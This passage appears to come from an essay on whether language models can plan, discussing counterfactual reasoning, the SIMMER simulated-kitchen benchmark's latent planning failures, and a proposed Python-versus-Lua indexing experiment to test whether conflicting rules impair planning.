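The distinction between competence and performance can also be misused, because anyone who believes a model is competent can blame each failure on performance. That explanation is testable only if it specifies the obstacle and predicts that the model will succeed without it. For example, if models fail in SokoBench's long corridors because they miscount identical characters, they should do much better when each square has its own name.

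The help must not give away the answer either. Kambhampati describes people who keep asking a model to try again until its plan is right. Because they know which plan is right, they may be doing the work that the test was supposed to measure. The solved base 9 sums raise a similar but milder doubt, since GPT-4 may have learned something from them as well as being reminded of what it knew.

Planning might also involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence for two distinct ones in language models. The tests consist of 1,040 questions of eight kinds, including which actions are possible, what state an action leads to and whether a given state can be reached. If the abilities are separate, a model could be good at predicting the result of an action but bad at choosing one, and a single verdict on whether it can plan would be misleading.

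For someone who relies on an agent, its actual performance matters most. An agent that can apply a changed rule but fails to do so in one task out of ten may still do damage.

### Assuming something false in order to refute it

Mathematicians regularly reason from false premises. To prove that the square root of 2 can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, they suppose that it can, and write it as a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is even too. But a and b can't both be even if a/b is in lowest terms, so the supposition was false.

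To write such a proof, a model has to maintain a false premise and combine it with facts about even numbers that the premise doesn't change. The Paris question tests the same abilities over fewer steps. But the proof is in many textbooks, so a model could also recall the method.

A new proof is better evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported in November that a mathematician had found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude couldn't have recalled the complete proof from its training text, because no finished proof could have been there.

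The result is weaker evidence about how models reason from counterfactual premises. A mathematician could try to prove the hypothesis by supposing that one of these points lies off the line, but nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so that supposition would not have contradicted a known fact. A person and Claude also produced the result together, so it doesn't show by itself how much of the strategy came from Claude.

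Proof by contradiction is also simpler than most "what if" questions in that the mathematician keeps every other established fact, and any contradiction completes the proof. Someone asking what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on has to decide which other facts would have changed.

LeCun was unimpressed by the proof and joked that an AI that still can't drive would be a strange superintelligence. That fits the exception he had made for mathematics a month earlier. But the exception makes his position harder to reconcile with the four-step argument, because finding a long proof seems to require choosing steps based on what they will make possible later. If models can do this in mathematics, the claim that they don't plan can only apply to other subjects.

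Earlier models did badly at a much smaller task of this kind. One can show that a planning goal is impossible by supposing that a plan exists and deriving a contradiction, such as a block being in two places at once. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible problems in an obfuscated Blocksworld, it recognised 16 as impossible and wrote full plans for 79. It also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

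### Long tasks and checking

Completing a long task without human help doesn't prove that an agent plans, even if thousands of its actions have to work together. The agent can also succeed by trying something, seeing what happens and correcting its mistakes. A programmer who runs the code after every change needs much less foresight than one who has to get it right the first time.

Work in mathematics can rely on similar checking. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), a mathematician's account from October, describes using models to look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, and finds that they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors in it, and then reads it critically himself. A good result is evidence that the whole process works, and the foresight of the model that wrote the first draft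 is only part of that process.

The most informative long tasks are therefore those in which a mistake causes no visible problem until it is too late to correct. An agent can't discover such a mistake by trial and error, so it has to foresee it.

### Cooking plans with delayed faults

SIMMER tests for mistakes like these. Lu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and asked models for complete plans for 100 dishes. A program carries out each plan and tracks what is raw, dirty or switched on. It records an immediate failure when an action is impossible, such as picking up an egg with full hands. A latent failure spoils the result without stopping the plan. For example, a cook who slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same unwashed board can finish every step, but the salad is unsafe to eat.

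The researchers tested six models in March 2026, and no model produced error-free plans more than 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in 56% of its plans, the highest share, and Claude Opus 4.6 had them in 29%, the lowest. In one plan, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon, touched the bread with unwashed hands and left the stove on.

Lu and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the model checked its draft against a list of common faults. In the second, called the foresight prompt, the model had to predict the effects of each action before choosing it.

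| Latent failures per plan | Original prompt | Checklist review | Foresight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

The foresight prompt cut Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures by 72% and GPT-5.4's by 69%. This looks like evidence that models can foresee consequences but often don't unless asked, which would be a failure of performance.

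But besides asking for foresight, the prompt named particular hazards, including unwashed hands, shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs. When the researchers tested its parts separately on GPT-5.4, keeping track of the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13. The safety checks alone halved latent failures to 0.55. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from telling the model what to look for.

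The checklist review supports this interpretation. It also named the hazards, and in the two strongest models it did about as well as foresight against latent failures, without having the models imagine each action in advance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also reason more in the foresight runs than in the original ones. GPT-5.4 went from low to high reasoning effort, so some of its gain may have come from the extra reasoning.

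SIMMER also shows how feedback can hide a lack of foresight. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action (a method called ReAct), its immediate failures nearly disappeared, falling to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose to 1.98. Latent failures increased because the simulator gave no warning of them and the extra actions created more chances for them to occur.

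These failures don't involve counterfactual premises. The kitchen follows mostly ordinary rules, and the models presumably know that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. Models can therefore miss the consequences of their actions even when nothing conflicts with what they have learned, and these results can't show what effect a conflicting premise would have.

### When a plan depends on a changed rule

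A narrower argument still holds despite these objections. If models sometimes slip back to familiar facts and rules, they should plan worse when a plan depends on a premise that conflicts with those facts or rules. This argument requires only that the premise be counterfactual, not that planning in general be counterfactual reasoning.

Suppose a user tells an agent that Python, which counts list positions from 0, now counts them from 1. The agent has a list of files, "payroll", "draft", "contracts" and "notes", and has to delete "draft" and "notes". It must write both commands before running either.

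Under the new rule, "draft" is in position 2. Deleting it moves the later files up, which puts "notes" in position 3. The correct plan is to delete position 2 and then position 3.

An agent that forgets the new rule will count from 0, placing "draft" in position 1 and, after the first deletion, "notes" in position 2. But under the new rule position 1 holds "payroll", so the first command deletes that instead. This leaves "draft", "contracts" and "notes", and the second command deletes "contracts". The agent has deleted the two files it should have kept, and Python has reported no error.

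An agent could also apply the new rule to the first command but not to the second, deleting "draft" correctly and then "contracts" by mistake. In both cases the agent knows how to delete files and how the list shifts, but it does not reliably apply the premise.

The agent has to override one fact about Python and keep nearly everything else. The instruction leaves some doubt about what to keep, as counterfactual premises often do. For instance, it isn't clear whether Python's `range` function should still start at 0, so a fair test would have to settle such details in advance.

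In 2023, GPT-4 did much worse at predicting what programs would output under this rule, but that test involved reading programs rather than planning, and the model is obsolete. Results on obfuscated planning problems don't settle the matter either, because an arbitrary name removes the help a familiar name gives but doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

### An experiment that could decide

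The most direct test would be to give a model the same planning problem with and without a conflicting premise. The file problem would work, but counting from 1 might be harder for reasons unrelated to habit. The programming language Lua normally counts from 1, so also testing the model in Lua could separate the effect of habit from those other reasons.

| | Positions start at 0 | Positions start at 1 |
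|---|---|---|
| Python | Usual rule | Conflicts with habit |
| Lua | Conflicts with habit | Usual rule |

Every prompt would state the indexing rule, even when it is the language's usual one, and allow the same amount of reasoning. If counting from 1 is harder in itself, models should do worse with it in both Python and Lua. If conflict with the usual rule makes the task harder, they should do worse in Python when counting from 1 and in Lua when counting from 0.

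The test should also include single questions, such as which file is in position 2, to check that the model has understood the rule. Plans of different lengths would then show whether planning adds a difficulty of its own. A model with a 3% chance at each step of failing to apply the counterfactual rule would get 97% of one-step plans right but only 74% of ten-step plans. Accuracy would have to fall more steeply than that, and more steeply than it does under the usual rule, to suggest that the conflict interferes with planning as well as with individual steps.

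The model would have to write the whole plan before seeing any results, as in SIMMER's main test, because an agent that saw "payroll" disappear could notice its mistake and start counting from 1.

The failed plans would be as informative as the scores. A model that only recalled plans for ordinary Python should fail almost every time under the new rule, and its plans should delete the files selected by the old rule. A model that can plan but sometimes stops applying the new rule should often succeed, and many of its failed plans should start correctly and switch to the old rule partway through.
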